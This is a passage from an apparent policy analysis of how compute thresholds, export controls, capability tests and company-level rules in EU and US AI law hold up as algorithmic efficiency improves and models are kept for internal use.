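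A company could also keep its best model to itself. Ord explains that under the EU's rules, oversight of a model above the threshold begins only when the company places it on the EU market. His main concern is the loop that AlphaGo Zero used, in which a model thinks at length and its successor learns to give the resulting answers directly. This thinking would count as training compute and could take the total far above 10^25 FLOP. But if the company used the model only for its own research, regulators and the public might not know how capable it had become.

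Ruiloba Portilla finds this worry harder to dismiss than the one about run-time thinking. Developers are choosing smaller models that are cheap to run, and the cost of running models on a broad set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year by the median estimate, or 27-fold by another method that excludes an extreme case. Both trends make it cheaper to generate huge numbers of worked solutions for the next model to learn from. They don't show that any company has succeeded in improving its models this way, and models that are cheap to run are also useful for serving customers.

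American rules are better suited to covering internal models. Under SB 53, anyone who has started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer, whether or not they release it. The July FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and SAFE would require tests before internal use begins.

### If most of the cost is waste

If better algorithms keep removing waste, any fixed compute threshold will gradually stop covering models with the abilities it was meant to cover. Suppose the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, would have needed only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026. To keep covering such models, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of ten every 2.1 years, or every year if efficiency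 improved tenfold a year.

Whether a regulator should lower the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, helps to show why by distinguishing two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest companies, can train a better model than before.

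If a leading company can afford a training run of 10^27 FLOP and a start-up can afford one of 10^25, a tenfold efficiency gain lets the start-up train a model that used to take 10^26 FLOP, but the leader can now train one that would have taken 10^28. The leader is still ahead by a factor of 100 and will probably discover any new dangerous ability first. If efficiency improves threefold a year and the start-up's budget doesn't change, the start-up will reach that ability about four years later. Copying could shorten the delay to months.

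A computing threshold meant to catch every model with a dangerous ability has to fall over time, because a start-up could reach the same ability later with a tenth of the computation. If the regulator only wants to identify the leading developers, the threshold can stay where it is or rise as they build bigger models. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the regulator raise its thresholds, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the regulator could still identify the leaders but would miss the start-up.

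Lower thresholds also cover more developers. When a draft bill with a 10^25 threshold circulated in Congress in October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Computation gets cheaper every year, so even a fixed threshold covers more start-ups over time, and lowering it as algorithms improved would cover them sooner. Regulators could keep the burden small by asking little of most developers, perhaps a short form and a standard test, and auditing only the models that do worryingly well on the test.

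Low thresholds may need to be cut less often than high ones, because much of the measured algorithmic progress appeared only in large training runs. At the rates Forethought estimated for 2017 to 2025, a threshold would have to fall tenfold every 1.8 years if training runs kept growing, but every 3.7 years if they stayed at 10^18 FLOP. A treaty that stopped training runs from growing would therefore prevent some of the algorithmic progress that would otherwise undermine it.

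No threshold would help much if Byrnes is right that there is a simple learning algorithm nobody has discovered yet. Training an AI with it might take only a quarter of MIRI's lowest limit, on a single gaming card. Hundreds of millions of people own graphics cards, and governments can't monitor them all.

### Should governments restrict research?

Some people conclude that governments would have to limit research into better algorithms as well as computing power. MIRI's proposed treaty would do both. Governments can't take back an algorithm once it has been published, and each improvement makes existing chips more dangerous, even if no new chips cross a border. A ban on this research could be fairly narrow, since only a small share of scientists work on making advanced AI more efficient.

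The case against banning such research is mostly practical. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so enforcing a ban might require governments to read researchers' messages and watch what they do on ordinary computers. The research also makes AI cheaper for hospitals and safety researchers. If some countries refused to join, the most secretive might make the next breakthrough.

A ban on research would add least to limits on chips if discoveries need large experiments, because those limits already restrict that kind of research. Researchers with only a few chips might never have noticed how good the transformer was, for example. A ban would add most if one clever person could find Byrnes's algorithm at home, but it would then also be hardest to enforce.

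Governments might find it easier to limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI. A few large companies will probably be the first to automate research, and they are much easier to inspect than every researcher in the world. Under SAFE, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

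### Tests, companies and data centres

Regulators could instead judge models by what they can do. Capability tests measure dangerous abilities directly, so it doesn't matter whether an ability came from training, copying or a better algorithm. Ord says the EU could already use these tests to decide which models pose systemic risk, because the AI Act lets it designate models based on their capabilities, but California would have to change its law.

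A test is useful only if the model gets a realistic amount of computation. For example, AISI's tests with a low token limit badly underestimated how well the same models could hack with a higher one. The right budget is what a determined attacker would spend, which may be thousands of times more than an ordinary customer pays. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference compute. Even a good test comes too late to prevent a dangerous model from being trained, and regulators can't test a model they don't know exists.

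Rules can also apply to companies instead of individual models. Ord suggests that the risk of hidden internal progress may favour this approach, and that requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and near-term plans would be very valuable. Company-level rules would also cover the experiments that thresholds for individual models miss. OpenAI used less than a tenth of its 2024 research compute on the final training runs for its released models, so most of its search took place outside those runs. The spending tiers in the July FRONTIER Act would reach such a company if it had trained at least one model above 10^26, whatever the size of its other models.

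| Measure | Irreducible search | Reusable search | Removable waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute thresholds | Useful if set low enough to allow for run-time thinking | Catch the first developer but may miss copies | Must keep falling to catch the same abilities |
| Chip export controls | Limit large-scale use but not single tasks | Delay discoveries more than copying | Weaken as algorithms improve |
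| Protecting model weights | Less important, except against small-scale misuse | Most important | Important until others find the same method |
| Monitoring data centres | Useful, but inference can spread over many sites | Useful before a discovery, weak afterwards | Weakens as training runs shrink |
| Rules on large companies | Effective | Effective for leaders, weak for copiers | Effective until small companies can do the same |
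| Capability tests with large budgets | Effective but expensive | Effective if regulators can find the copies | Effective if regulators can find the models |

Capability tests and rules on large companies are the most robust measures, and they complement each other. Company rules help regulators find models, including those that never reach the market, and tests show what those models can do. Training thresholds remain a cheap first filter for finding new developers, as long as regulators can lower them and designate models below them for regulation. If small groups can build dangerous AI with little computation, regulators may not find the models in time with any of these measures, and society would have to rely more on defences such as secure software.

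Timing also matters more if takeoff is fast. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most of the bill's other measures would not start for 18 months. In those 18 months, the computation needed for a given ability would fall about fivefold if efficiency improved threefold a year, and about 30-fold if it improved tenfold a year.
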